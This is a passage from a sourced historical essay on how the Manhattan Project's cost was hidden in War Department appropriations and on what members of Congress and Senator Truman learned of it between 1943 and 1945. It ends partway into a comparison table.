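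She then read the floor debates in both chambers. One senator objected to a provision he thought had nothing to do with the military, but she found no real argument about the bill's contents and no complaint that it was moving too fast. She could not tell whether the leaders had quietly prevented questions or the heading was too dull to attract any.

The law does not fit this account very well. The act for fiscal 1945 gave Expediting Production only $100 in new money on top of its old balances, so no $800 million appeared under that heading for Rayburn to protect. At least part of what the War Department needed from Congress was permission to keep spending money it had already received.

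The tiny entry may even have been the better disguise. By 1944 most of the country's new munitions plants were running, so it made sense for an account that paid for building them to get almost nothing. The bomb project was still spending heavily on its own plants, so it was growing inside an account that seemed to be closing down.

The printed figures do not show the bomb's share of the account. A share of the $100 would be meaningless, so the previous year's $657 million is a more useful comparison. A request for $600 million would have taken about nine-tenths of that sum, and $800 million would have exceeded it. Either large balances remained from before 1943, or other accounts supplied part of the money. Groves's statement that two accounts provided most of the money favors the second explanation. He also says that for fiscal 1945 and 1946 the project had to ask for new funds, which it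 concealed inside other requests. Some of the 1944 money may therefore have been in the engineers' account rather than the one that later became famous.

The balances, whatever their size, did not last the year. By February 1945 the War Department was short of Expediting Production money and had to ask a House subcommittee to let it transfer funds from elsewhere.

The leaders' promise had no legal force. Rayburn could keep his colleagues from asking questions, but he could not authorize spending by himself. The War Department's authority to build the plants came from the broad wording of the appropriations acts, which both chambers had passed. If a court or an auditor had later challenged the spending, officials would have had to point to the text of those acts, because a private meeting in the Speaker's office would not have helped them much.

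### What the project cost in the end

Groves said the War Department had set aside a total of about $2.3 billion for the project, and that the project had spent $2.191 billion of it by December 31, 1946, the last day before the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. The difference of about $109 million, or just under 5 percent, need not mean that any money was missing, since some contracts would still have been unpaid.

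Other sums appear in accounts of the funding, and writers often treat them as rivals when they describe different moments.

| Sum | What it refers to | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million or more | Estimated need for fiscal 1945 | National Counterintelligence Center |
| $800 million | The request that Congress is said to have hidden in 1944 | The New York Times |
| $1 billion | A request by General Marshall, undated | Senator Tydings in 1947, quoted by Pry |
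| $1.2 billion | Spent by February 1945 | Patterson |
| $2.191 billion | Spent by the end of 1946 | Groves, quoted by Pry |
| $2.3 billion | Allocated over the whole period | Groves, quoted by Pry |

The $600 million and the $800 million may both be right. The project's leaders worked out the lower sum as a minimum before they approached Congress, and estimates for the bomb often rose, so the final request could easily have been a third larger. But the $600 million is described more clearly, with a fiscal year and an explanation of why the old accounts could not cover it. Edmondson gives $800 million as the amount that officials asked Congress to pass secretly, and the only heading she links it to received $100. Until somebody matches the $800 million to a line in a War Department request, $600 million or more is the safer figure for what the project needed that year.

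When Patterson told the House subcommittee in February 1945 that the project had cost $1.2 billion, most appropriators had not yet heard any figure. The project had by then spent more than half of what it would spend by the end of 1946.

Groves's totals are not broken down by year, so the project's share of the budget at its peak can only be estimated roughly. In fiscal 1945 the federal government spent about $93 billion, of which the War Department spent about $50 billion. If the project used between $600 million and $800 million that year, it accounted for 1.2 to 1.6 percent of War Department spending and less than 1 percent of all federal spending. Even $1 billion would have been only 2 percent of the department's spending and a little over 1 percent of the government's.

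Those percentages explain much of how the secret survived. In 1939 the whole federal government spent roughly $9 billion, and no account in that budget could have hidden $600 million a year.

### What the New York Times added, and what its critic says

Edmondson's research first appeared in January 2024 as a front-page New York Times article, which reached more readers than anything historians had written on the subject. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post, endorses a critique by Barton Bernstein, an emeritus historian at Stanford who has written extensively on nuclear history, and quotes his main charges. Bernstein wrote that Edmondson had reported what "has mostly been long known" without saying so, had made a number of errors, and had ignored decades of books by historians who know the archives. He also accused the newspaper of refusing to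 publish even modest corrections.

He is right that little of it was new. Groves had described the House briefing and the Rayburn procedure in print in 1962. Long before 2024, published histories had named all seven legislators and described most of what happened at both meetings.

The charge of error is harder to weigh, because the passages that Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes do not identify any mistake. Checking the article's central claim against the statute does reveal a problem, though. Edmondson had not found the bill when she wrote the article and relied on the hearing report; a graduate student in London later sent her the text. The $100 entry in the statute undermines the picture of a single large line item passing unnoticed, but it does not disprove that Congress helped to fund the bomb through Expediting Production.

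Bernstein's verdict seems too harsh on Thomas's memoir, which is useful because the fullest accounts of the two briefings come from the people who were asking for the money. Edmondson also looked for Rayburn's side. At her request, a reference intern searched folders by hand at the Austin library that keeps his papers, but found nothing. She concluded that the legislators had worked to keep the matter out of their records. She may be right, but one would also expect to find nothing if Rayburn did a lot of his business by talking.

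In the *Statecraft* interview she also passed on a theory from Tim Weiner, a former *Times* reporter and the author of *Blank Check*, that the black budget, the part of military and intelligence spending that the government hides from the public, began with the 1944 Expediting Production item. Weiner has a point in a narrow sense, because 1944 was when congressional leaders knew about the disguised bomb money and helped to hide it. But bomb money had been moving under innocent headings since 1942, and the item was not the start of secret money in general, since Congress had openly voted the secretary of war a fund for confidential purposes in 1943.

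The project's own record of its dealings with Congress is probably the best place to settle the remaining questions. In late 1944 Groves commissioned an internal history of the project, which grew to thirty-six volumes under Gavin Hadden, a longtime civilian employee of the Corps of Engineers. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified government files, lists among them a chapter called "Legislative Contacts of Manhattan District" and appendices to a volume on fiscal procedures. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, all the volumes are now online, and parts of about a third of them remain classified. Less is secret, then, than the *Statecraft* interviewer thought, who said a third of the history was. The fiscal appendices are the obvious place to look for the $800 million. The chapter on Congress calls for more caution, because Groves's organization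 wrote it when he expected to have to defend the spending.

### How many members knew

Most accounts put the number of legislators who knew the secret at seven. Edmondson told *Statecraft* "seven or eight", and the interview's introduction gives eight. Seven is the better number for the briefings, because the National Counterintelligence Center and Pry both name only the same three representatives and four senators.

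The uncertainty is partly about what counts as knowing. The seven learned about the weapon. The "few members" of the Appropriations Committee in Groves's account learned that certain items were special, and nobody seems to have written down who they were or how many. Patterson recorded that when the War Department asked for new money, he and General Marshall had told the House subcommittee on the Army's budget in secret sessions that the engineers' account and Expediting Production were so large because of this project. So the members of that subcommittee knew that a big secret project existed and which accounts were funding it, but not that its purpose was to build a bomb.

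This seems to conflict with Groves's claim that the committee would need no further explanation. Patterson is the more reliable source because he had testified himself and wrote at the time, while Groves was summarizing an agreement eighteen years later. Most likely, the leaders offered to spare the War Department any questions, but the department thought it wise to tell the subcommittee a little anyway.

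It also helps explain the claim that nobody ever mentioned the bomb in committee, which someone who worked for a Senate committee could have made honestly. Patterson describes sessions only in the House, where he and Marshall spoke of a project, not a weapon. A staff member who sat through every Senate hearing on the bill would have heard nothing about the bomb, because the four senators got their briefing in Barkley's office.

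Tydings's story fits less well. In it, Marshall asks the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and tells it not to ask why. Tydings told the story at a 1947 Senate hearing on the bill that became the National Security Act, and Pry took it from a 1975 law review article about secret funding for the CIA. The amount matches neither figure for 1944. The story would also make the Rayburn procedure pointless, since the leaders had set it up so that nobody would have to ask a committee for money without saying what it was for. Marshall did testify off the record, so Tydings may have embellished a real occasion, but his story is a poor guide to how Congress approved the money.

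The secret nearly got out even among so few people. Rayburn told a historian years later that, shortly after the meeting with Stimson, he had seen one of the members who attended it talking to a reporter. The member looked guilty, and Rayburn guessed that he was revealing the secret. Rayburn asked the reporter whether he was a good American who loved his country. He then told him not to print what he had just heard, and the reporter kept quiet.

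If Rayburn meant the February meeting, the suspect must have been McCormack or Martin, the only other legislators in the room. But he may have meant one of the four senators or an appropriator who had heard less, or he may have misjudged the conversation altogether. The reporter probably had reasons besides patriotism for holding the story. Since June 1943 the Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary code for the wartime press, had been asking editors to print nothing about atomic energy, uranium or secret weapons. A newspaper that ran the story would have had to defy both that request and the Speaker while relying on a single source.

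## Early 1945: Members of the appropriations committees demand answers

Stimson had briefed only seven legislators about the bomb, but by February 1945 many more had heard rumors, and some were losing patience. The best record of their complaints is the memorandum that Patterson sent Stimson on February 25, the day after a tense meeting with three of them. He wrote that getting money from Congress without revealing the secret had been "a constant problem". Members disliked the project's size and cost, and they disliked not being told officially what it was for.

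### What members heard from home

Patterson thought the talk was inevitable. The Army had struggled to recruit the project's 120,000 workers, and their work seemed mysterious. They had families and neighbors, and many could complain to a representative. He considered the rumors of waste typical of any large construction job.

The Army tried hard to prevent leaks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, which summarizes a declassified volume of the project's own history, security agents investigated more than 1,500 cases of "loose talk" or leaked information from September 1943 onward. They usually reprimanded the employee and warned him about the Espionage Act. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed the agents with sermons that contrasted the energy in uranium-235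 with the greater power of God. The agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

The 1,500 cases are investigations, and nothing connects any of them to a member of Congress. But they suggest that people talked a lot, even under threat of prosecution. Much of what constituents complained about was not secret. For example, a family that had lost its farm to the project could tell a congressman about it without knowing anything about uranium.

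Some of the talk reached the newspapers. The National Counterintelligence Center describes a late 1943 *Washington Post* column saying that the Truman Committee was about to investigate a "half-a-billion dollar" War Department project in Washington State. A Spokane newspaper printed the item the same day, and the wire services picked it up. At almost the same time, Tennessee newspapers reported that General Thomas Frazier, who ran the state's draft system, had said the Clinton Engineer Works (the Army's name for the Oak Ridge site) was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread far.

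For a short time in 1943, newspaper readers in Tennessee could learn that the secret plant was making a weapon. By his own account, Patterson did not tell House appropriators this in February 1945. The *Post* also published its cost figure more than a year before he gave the appropriators one.

The Army could be more open with local people than with most members of Congress, who could not get an officer to tell them anything. The Office of Censorship had advised the Army to allow some local news about Clinton and Hanford, the site in Washington State, because complete silence would attract more attention. At Hanford, where the contractor Du Pont needed housing for thousands of workers, Lieutenant Colonel Franklin Matthias spoke at service clubs in nearby towns to answer the rumors.

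Members could learn from rumor where the project was and how big it had become, but not reliably whether it was well run. They heard a great deal about houses and roads but almost nothing about the greatest risk, that the plants would not work, because most employees did not know what their own plant made. Officials had even given workers at the electromagnetic plant a false explanation of the process and its product.

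### Engel's demand

Patterson recalled that about a year earlier Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House appropriations subcommittee for the Army, had insisted on visiting the project at once to find out whether the stories of waste were true. Patterson eventually talked him out of it, "at least for the time being". The National Counterintelligence Center says that Engel had wanted to go to Clinton and dates this to late 1943 rather than early 1944, though Patterson may have been rounding.

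The matter came up again in February 1945, around the time Patterson put the project's cost at $1.2 billion in a closed hearing of the deficiency subcommittee, which handled extra requests to House appropriators during the year. Engel, the appropriator who had pressed hardest for information, did not sit on the subcommittee and was presumably absent.

He wrote to Stimson instead. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves’s Interview*, recorded in January 1965, Groves recalled how seriously the War Department took Engel, who had threatened to make a speech about "this terrific waste" unless he could see Oak Ridge. Stimson left General Somervell standing in the outer office and spent most of an afternoon working on a letter with Groves. When Harvey Bundy, one of Stimson's closest assistants, suggested a different wording, Stimson lost his temper and ordered him out, saying that Groves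 knew Congress and Bundy did not.

Groves was speaking twenty years later, and he placed the threatened speech in the Senate, although Engel served in the House. The interviewer also named Engel before Groves did. But the threat matches what Patterson reported at the time. Groves gave no date for the afternoon, and his claim that the letter "worked beautifully" makes more sense if Stimson sent it after Patterson's memorandum, because Engel was still furious in late February.

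John Taber of New York warned Patterson of this a few days before the memorandum and suggested that they all talk. On Saturday, February 24, Patterson went to Taber's office with Groves and a War Department official named Madigan. Engel was there, along with Taber and Richard Wigglesworth of Massachusetts, two Republicans from the deficiency subcommittee. The National Counterintelligence Center says that Engel visited Patterson, but Patterson's account dates from the day after the meeting and is more likely to be right about the location.

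Patterson told Engel that it had been indiscreet to dictate such a letter to a stenographer, and reminded him that Stimson had already talked to the Speaker and the other leaders. He said Engel could trust the project because Bush and other highly qualified people supported it, some of the country's most capable companies were building it, and Groves worked on nothing else. He called it the War Department's most secret and most important project and said nobody should discuss it in public.

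Patterson also said that he did not know what the project was. He may have said this to end the questions. But Groves's rule against sharing secrets with people just because of their rank also applied inside the War Department, so Patterson may have known less than his position would suggest. If he was telling the truth, the official who supervised the Expediting Production account and defended it before Congress could not have explained what the money was for.

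Engel replied that, as a member of the Appropriations Committee, he had a duty to ask why the War Department was spending public money. He said he had gone as far as he would go and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Engel wanted to know what the project was for. Patterson had offered him a list of impressive people who approved of it, but would not or could not tell him its purpose.

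### Land, roads and houses

The conversation then turned to what Patterson called "ordinary facilities". Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendly throughout, urged him to let Engel see a rough breakdown of the money spent so far on land, roads, housing and industrial plants. Engel indicated that this might be enough, although he was still very anxious to visit Tennessee.

A breakdown suited Patterson because the rumors were largely about these items. Engel could compare the price of a house or a stretch of road with prices at other Army sites without learning what the plants were for, so officials could answer the charge of waste and keep the secret. The House was due to debate the deficiency subcommittee's report on Wednesday, so Stimson had to decide by Tuesday night.

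Patterson recommended the idea, and his staff began preparing the paper. His recommendation listed "land, housing, roads, etc." but not the industrial plants, which Taber and Wigglesworth had included. The omission may have been shorthand, but the plants accounted for most of the money and nearly all the risk, so a figure for them would have been the most likely to prompt more questions. Patterson hoped only that the paper would satisfy Engel for now.

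Engel's scrutiny would have been a weak check on the project. He might have caught the Army overpaying for houses, but he could not have judged whether the country needed three ways of making bomb material. Congress's habit of looking for small savings, which Harris described in the ordinary Army budget, helped the War Department here.

It is unclear whether Engel ever saw the figures, and the National Counterintelligence Center's account does not mention them. According to that account, Stimson sought help from the House leaders, found that Rayburn was away, and turned to Taber. Stimson and Taber met with Engel and persuaded him not to object on the House floor, but only after promising that he could visit some of the project's "outside installations".

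### Five representatives visit Oak Ridge

Patterson had proposed a larger inspection, in which two senators and two representatives would visit the two main sites. He suggested that congressional leaders choose members of outstanding discretion. He advised Stimson to discuss this with the leaders he had already briefed and "also the chairmen of the Appropriations Committees". The wording implies that Stimson had not yet talked to Clarence Cannon, the Missouri Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee.

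Roosevelt approved the idea of a visit, and on April 10 Stimson went to Oak Ridge with Groves to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen", a phrase the National Counterintelligence Center quotes. Groves said in the Nuclear Museum interview that Stimson had been reluctant to go but did not want to admit to the legislators that he had never been there. The Army built ramps at the entrances to make the tour easier for the 77-year-old secretary, which started a rumor that Roosevelt was coming.

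Stimson, the cabinet officer who answered to Congress for the project, first saw its Tennessee plants about two and a half years after Groves took charge, and he went because legislators were going to visit. Engel's persistence had made Stimson look at what he was vouching for, but he still had to take the science on trust. When Groves showed him simple drawings of atoms on the flight down, Stimson said he could not understand a word.

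Groves and Stimson had an appointment with Rayburn on April 13 to arrange the congressional visit, which Groves said was meant "to quell this Engle business". Roosevelt died the day before, so they had to postpone the appointment. Truman then consented to the visit, and in May Rayburn helped choose five members of the House Appropriations Committee: Cannon, George Mahon of Texas, J. Buell Snyder of Pennsylvania, Taber and Engel.

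The five spent two days at Oak Ridge, guided by Groves and the district engineer, Colonel Kenneth Nichols. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they came back convinced that the money had been well spent and ready to support the project's requests for fiscal 1946. The Center does not give the exact dates, list what Groves showed them, or say whether he told them the plants were making material for a bomb.

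Their approval is decent evidence against the more extreme stories of waste. Engel had gone looking for waste, and in two days the visitors could examine the housing and roads and see the size of the plants. But nobody could tell from a tour whether the plants would produce enough material for a weapon, or whether a smaller program would have been enough. The National Counterintelligence Center mentions no auditor or independent engineer in the party, and the visitors' guides were the men who had spent the money. No senators saw the atomic sites until after Japan surrendered, when a group went to Hanford.

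Engel got inside by threatening to make a public speech, after polite requests had failed. He relied on the threat because he had little chance of defeating the funding request by himself. He dropped the threat in February, when the House was about to vote on the money, and made his inspection in May.

### Fear of an investigation

Officials also worried about an investigation after the war. In the best-known remark about it, Madigan said that if the project succeeded, there would be no investigation, and if it did not, "they won't investigate anything else." Arjun Makhijani, president of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, quotes the remark from Groves's 1962 memoir in a 1995 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He describes it as part of a status report and connects it with the congressional demands of 1944. The exact words depend on Groves's memory, but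 they fit the concerns of someone who attended the meeting with Engel.

James Byrnes, director of the Office of War Mobilization, which coordinated the war economy, expressed the same fear in writing. He had served 24 years in the House and Senate, according to the Nuclear Museum, so he knew how legislators would behave if they felt deceived. On March 3, 1945, six days after Patterson's memorandum, he wrote to Roosevelt that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Makhijani cites Byrnes's memorandum from the National Archives. It is stronger evidence than Madigan's remark because Byrnes wrote it before anyone knew whether the bomb would work.

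Later writers sometimes change what Byrnes was warning about. *Hiroshima AND Nagasaki*, a post on Antiwar.com, says he told Roosevelt that a scandal would follow if the United States did not use the bomb. Byrnes's sentence, as Makhijani quotes it, is about the project failing, and so is Madigan's remark. Legislators might well have been angry if the Army had kept a working bomb in storage, but neither man mentioned that possibility in these quotations.

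### Did the hidden spending create pressure to use the bomb?

Makhijani thinks that fear of Germany started the project, but that once it was consuming so much money and material, the officials in charge had to show that it had a decisive effect on the war. He points out that the American effort did not slow after the discovery in late 1944 that Germany had made almost no progress toward a bomb. In *Reflections on the Atomic Destruction of Hiroshima and the Present Nuclear Resurgence*, Makhijani (2024) argues that the work sped up so that the bomb would be ready for use before the war ended.

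The more direct evidence concerns Byrnes. In the spring of 1945 Truman made him his representative on the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists that advised on atomic policy. Byrnes's biographer David Robertson, quoted by Makhijani, writes that Byrnes wanted the bomb used "as quickly as possible in order to 'show results'", and without warning. Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first urged the government to study the bomb, met Byrnes but failed to convince him that hasty use would be disastrous. Szilard and his colleagues concluded that the money already spent was one of the arguments for using the bomb, according to an account by the historian John Dower quoted in a post at FPIF, a foreign policy website.

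The same argument appears in the Franck Report of June 1945, in which seven scientists connected with the project's Chicago laboratory opposed a surprise attack on Japan. They wrote that people could defend early use on the grounds that "the Congress and the American public will demand a return for their money". Dower treats this as one real political consideration among several. But the scientists were describing an argument they expected to meet, and they had no part in the final decision. Szilard also opposed use, and he was describing a man who had turned him down. Both sources are good evidence that people inside the project were making the argument in 1945, but weaker evidence that it persuaded the officials who decided.

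Those officials had other reasons, which they gave at the time. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), dated April 23, gives the purpose as winning the war sooner, "with a saving in American lives and treasure". Groves later said that Stimson cared about this above all. Groves needed no hidden motive to give this reason, though a general writing to his superior would naturally choose the most respectable one. The war against Japan was still killing Americans, and the Army was about to have a new weapon.

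Rivalry with the Soviet Union is the main competing explanation. Makhijani reported in 1995 that many historians had come to see the bombings as an attempt to intimidate the Soviets, with little connection to the war itself. On that view, worry about Congress could have played only a small part. Groves said he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took over the project. Byrnes gave a related reason on American television in January 1965, saying it had been "ever present in my mind" that the Pacific war should end before the Russians joined it (NZPA-Reuter, *War-time Ally Mistrusted*). He didn't mention appropriations, but that does not prove much, because a retired secretary of state was unlikely to tell viewers he had been thinking about them.

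Other historians emphasize that American leaders had already accepted the mass killing of civilians. By the spring of 1945, the Air Force had helped bomb Dresden and begun burning Japanese cities. After that, an atomic attack may not have seemed to need special justification, financial or otherwise.

The order of events is another reason not to give the money too much weight. On May 5, 1943, the Military Policy Committee discussed where to use the first bomb and favored a Japanese fleet in the harbor at Truk, in the Pacific. Its members preferred Japan to Germany because they thought the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. This was months before Engel first asked to visit, and nearly two years before Byrnes's warning. The discussion was speculative, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill still agreed only that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration",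 be used against Japan. Even so, some of the project's leaders assumed they would use the bomb well before they had much reason to fear Congress.

Fear of an investigation better explains why officials hurried to finish the bomb than why they dropped it. That fear gave them a reason to want a working weapon, and gave people like Byrnes a further reason to want the public to see one work. They would probably have used the bomb anyway, since the war was reason enough.

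It is also hard to separate the effect of hiding the money from the effect of spending so much, because an openly funded program of this size would have had to produce results too. But Congress would have knowingly voted for an open program and might have questioned its rising estimates along the way. If it had failed, the members who approved it would have shared the blame. Apart from seven leaders who had promised to keep quiet, almost nobody in Congress had knowingly approved an atomic bomb, so the rest could have investigated a failure as somebody else's mistake.

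## 1943 to 1945: What Truman knew as senator, vice president and president

Harry Truman had stronger means of finding out about the project than Engel, who had to threaten a public speech before the War Department would let him into Oak Ridge. As a senator from Missouri, Truman led the committee that investigated war spending, and in June 1943 its staff asked the War Department about the site in Washington State. Truman dropped the matter after a short telephone call with Stimson. Stimson had to explain the bomb to him when he became president less than two years later.

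### The Truman Committee and the land near Pasco

In March 1941 the Senate set up the Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program, soon known as the Truman Committee, with Truman as chairman. It could not appropriate money, but it could investigate almost any part of the defense program, including where the government put its plants and how contractors ran them. It could summon witnesses and demand documents, and unlike an appropriations subcommittee, it did not have to wait for a budget request. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Truman earned a national reputation by investigating corruption and incompetence at defense installations. His committee was better placed than any other in Congress to inspect the bomb project and publish what it found.

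Hanford was an obvious subject for complaints to Congress, because many landowners there had good reason to complain and needed no secret information to do it. In early 1943 the government took about 430,000 acres of semi-desert near the town of Pasco. The land comprised about 2,000 tracts, according to a War Department status report that the National Security Archive has published as *Hanford Engineer Works*. The Army bought 683 of them directly and went to court to take about 1,200 more, mostly in the summer of 1943. By the time of the report, the owners of 110 condemned tracts had received their final payment and the owners of another 226 had received part of it. The owners of roughly seven in ten condemned tracts had received nothing.

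The Department of Energy says the committee began asking about these land purchases in June 1943. Groves wanted to protect the secret and avoid publicity, so he had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations.

Other versions are more dramatic. *FDR's secretary of war stifles Truman's inquiry into suspicious defense plant* (History.com, 2009) says that Truman had asked the plant's managers to testify. The Nuclear Museum's profile of Truman says that he noticed millions of dollars going into the Expediting Production account and went to Stimson for an explanation. The transcript of their conversation fits neither version well. Stimson called Truman in response to a letter from the committee's staff. They talked about a plant and some machinery, and neither man mentioned a budget account.

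### The call of June 17, 1943

Stoff's *Manhattan Project: A Documentary History* (1991) prints the relevant part of the call. Stimson said he had received a letter about the Pasco plant from an assistant to Hugh Fulton, the committee's chief counsel. He said that he knew all about the plant personally, that he was one of "two or three men in the whole world" who did, and that the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman interrupted to say that he understood the situation and that Stimson would not have to say another word.

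Truman then explained that his staff had written because the committee had heard that a plant in Minneapolis, built for a similar purpose, had never been used, and that somebody was now removing its machinery and sending it to Pasco. His staff could not understand why. Stimson started to object, but Truman interrupted again. He said he needed nothing more if Stimson could assure him that the plant had a specific purpose and thought it was all right. Stimson replied that the purpose was "unique".

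Stimson had greatly exaggerated how few people knew. General Styer's list had already been longer than Stimson claimed a year earlier, and the number had grown since. Truman had no way of knowing this, so the claim made his exclusion seem much more natural than it was.

The question about the machinery also went unanswered, although it had little to do with the secret. The Minneapolis plant was probably the Gopher Ordnance Works, an explosives factory south of the city that Du Pont had built for the Army. Du Pont was also building Hanford, so the story may well have been true. Moving idle equipment could have been a sensible way to save money, or it could have meant the Army had wasted money on the first plant. The Truman Committee's job was to find out which, and Stimson could have let it investigate without revealing what Hanford would make.

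In the part of the call that Stoff prints, Stimson never asks the committee to stop, because Truman offers first. The Department of Energy adds that Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project. If so, Truman accepted a personal assurance from Stimson in place of oversight, as the House leaders did eight months later. The Nuclear Museum takes Truman's agreement as proof of Stimson's high reputation in Congress. That reputation was surely part of the reason, but a senator who ignored such a warning in wartime also risked exposing a weapon and taking the blame.

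### The letter to Schwellenbach

Truman soon found out more than Stimson had told him. In July 1943, about four weeks after the call, he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former Senate colleague who had become a federal judge in eastern Washington. Truman wrote that he knew something about the huge land deal there, that someone had told him it was for a plant that would produce a terrific explosion for a secret weapon, and that he hoped it would work.

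In the passage historians usually quote, Truman does not say who told him, and he writes about an explosion without mentioning atoms or uranium. Stimson had spoken only of a secret development with a unique purpose, so Truman must have learned about the explosion from someone else or guessed it. A senator with a staff of investigators and many contacts in Washington could easily have heard about it.

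The letter was a security breach by the Army's standards. Truman, who had promised to ask nothing, had described the plant's purpose to a judge whose court handled the government's land cases, and Army agents were about to start investigating hundreds of cases of loose talk. The letter also shows how little the call had achieved. Stimson had stopped the committee's questions about cost and management, but Truman had still learned the fact Stimson most wanted to protect, that Hanford was for a new weapon.

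### A second request in March 1944

Complaints about Hanford continued, and in March 1944 Truman went back to Stimson and asked him to let a committee representative look into the project. Stimson refused. In his diary for March 13, Stimson wrote that Truman had threatened him with dire consequences, and that he had told Truman he was following the president's orders. He called Truman a nuisance and not very trustworthy.

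Stimson wrote this entry in anger and for himself, so it is good evidence of how he felt but weaker evidence of how Truman behaved. Still, it undermines the idea that Truman simply deferred to him, because Truman backed off in 1943, waited nine months, and then pressed the question again.

Less than four weeks earlier, Stimson had briefed the three House leaders, and in June he briefed four senators, Barkley, White, Thomas and Bridges. Truman was not one of them, although he had asked about the project twice and none of the four is known to have asked about it at all. The War Department told these seven legislators because it needed them to get appropriations through Congress. It did not tell Truman, who could investigate how it was spending the money, because all it needed from him was to leave the project alone.

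### Did Roosevelt tell him anything?

The Democrats nominated Truman for vice president in July 1944, four months after the secretary of war had decided that he could not be trusted with the country's largest secret program. Roosevelt was visibly ill, and many delegates suspected they were choosing the next president. Truman had not wanted the job. In the *Tom L. Evans Oral History Interview, June 13, 1963* (Fuchs, 1966), Evans, a Kansas City friend, recalls that Truman telephoned him from the convention and asked for help in avoiding the nomination. Evans remembered Truman worrying that opponents would attack him for having his wife on his Senate payroll, and that he had no money for a national campaign.

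Roosevelt had few chances to tell Truman about the project privately. The two lunched on the White House lawn on August 18, 1944, and posed for campaign photographs. Roosevelt left for the Yalta conference soon after the inauguration in January 1945, and he spent the last two weeks of his life in Georgia. By the usual count, he and Truman met alone only twice during Truman's 82 days as vice president.

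The best evidence that Roosevelt told Truman nothing substantial about the bomb comes from the War Department's papers of April 1945. Stimson wrote to the new president that it was "a highly secret matter" and that Truman "ought to know about it". Groves prepared a paper for Truman that began by explaining what an atom is made of. Neither man expected Truman to have heard about the bomb from Roosevelt, and Stimson was one of the people Roosevelt would most likely have told about such a conversation.

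Truman's own account agrees, but it is less reliable. In his 1955 memoirs he says that Stimson's remark on the evening of April 12 was the first information he had received about the atomic bomb. That may be literally true, but the Schwellenbach letter shows that he already knew of a secret weapon, though he might not have known it was atomic. Roosevelt could still have given him a passing hint, but a later claim of one would need support from a note or diary entry written at the time. Even if confirmed, a hint over lunch would not have told Truman the cost, the schedule or the plans for using the bomb.

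### Wallace's place, and why Truman did not inherit it

Henry Wallace, Truman's predecessor as vice president, had known a great deal about the project because Roosevelt put him on the Top Policy Group in 1941. Wallace had bred hybrid corn before he entered politics and could follow a scientific argument better than most of the cabinet.

No law gave the vice president a seat on the Top Policy Group, so when Wallace left office in January 1945, Truman did not take his place. Groves's April paper still listed "Vice President Wallace" as a member and named no successor.

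Groves (1945) notes in *Atomic Fission Bombs* that Edward Stettinius, who became secretary of state in December 1944, learned about "the general situation soon after he took office". Under the law at the time, the secretary of state was next in line for the presidency after the vice president. From January to April 1945, Stettinius had therefore received an account of the bomb project while Truman, who was ahead of him in the line of succession, had not. Stettinius needed to know because the project involved agreements with foreign governments over uranium, but nobody seems to have considered Truman's place in the succession a reason to tell him.

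### April 12 and 13, 1945

On April 12, Truman was having a drink in Rayburn's private office at the Capitol when the White House summoned him. Rayburn had known about the bomb for almost fourteen months. That evening Truman took the oath and met the cabinet, which included Stimson and Wallace, by then secretary of commerce.

Stimson stayed behind after the meeting. According to Truman's memoirs, Stimson told him about an immense project to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power, but felt free to say no more, which left Truman puzzled. Stimson's letter to him twelve days later confirms that they spoke about it "shortly after you took office".

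Truman heard more the next day from James Byrnes, who had resigned as director of war mobilization at the start of the month, so a private citizen was the first person to give the new president any real description of the bomb. Truman recalled Byrnes telling him solemnly that the United States was perfecting an explosive great enough to destroy the world. Byrnes also thought the bomb might let the country dictate its terms at the end of the war. The Nuclear Museum contrasts this enthusiasm with Stimson's more sober view that the bomb would change relations between countries and force them to find new ways of keeping the peace.

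History.com attributes the line about destroying the world to Stimson and says that Truman recorded it in his diary on the night of the 12th. Truman's memoirs are more reliable here, because he was reporting what he had heard himself and clearly distinguished the two conversations. But he wrote them ten years later, so the exact words are uncertain.

Truman knew from 1943 that a large secret plant near Pasco was meant to produce a weapon. He seems not to have known its cost, its connection with Oak Ridge, or how close it was to producing a usable bomb. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders* and the Department of Energy both say that he did not know the Manhattan Project existed until the day after Roosevelt died, which is a fair description of what officials had told him.

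### The meeting of April 25

Truman's next substantial discussion of the bomb came almost two weeks later, and only after Stimson asked for it. In *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, dated April 24, Stimson (1945) wrote that the secret now affected foreign relations and all his own thinking about them, and that he had not urged a discussion sooner because of the pressure the president was under. The day before, Truman had spoken sharply to the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, about Poland. Truman had therefore settled on a firm line toward the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next atomic bomb, before anyone had properly briefed him on the American one.

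Stimson and Groves briefed Truman on April 25. (History.com dates the meeting to the 24th, but that was the day Stimson wrote to request it.) They brought a short paper by Stimson on what the bomb would mean and a 23-page report by Groves on the project. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), a history of Truman and nuclear weapons, finds that the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled years later that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Stimson told him that they could not be more concise because "this is a big project."

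Groves's report explained how the plants separated uranium-235 and made plutonium, and described two bomb designs. The gun type fired one piece of uranium into another. The implosion type used ordinary explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough to explode. Groves expected the gun bomb to have the force of 8,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and thought later bombs might reach 100,000. Scientific difficulties had delayed the implosion bomb and reduced its expected power, so he based his plans on the gun type.

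Groves's forecasts were close for the gun bomb and too cautious for the implosion bomb. The later dates below come from the Department of Energy, and the later yield comes from his report on the July test.

| What Groves told Truman in April | What happened |
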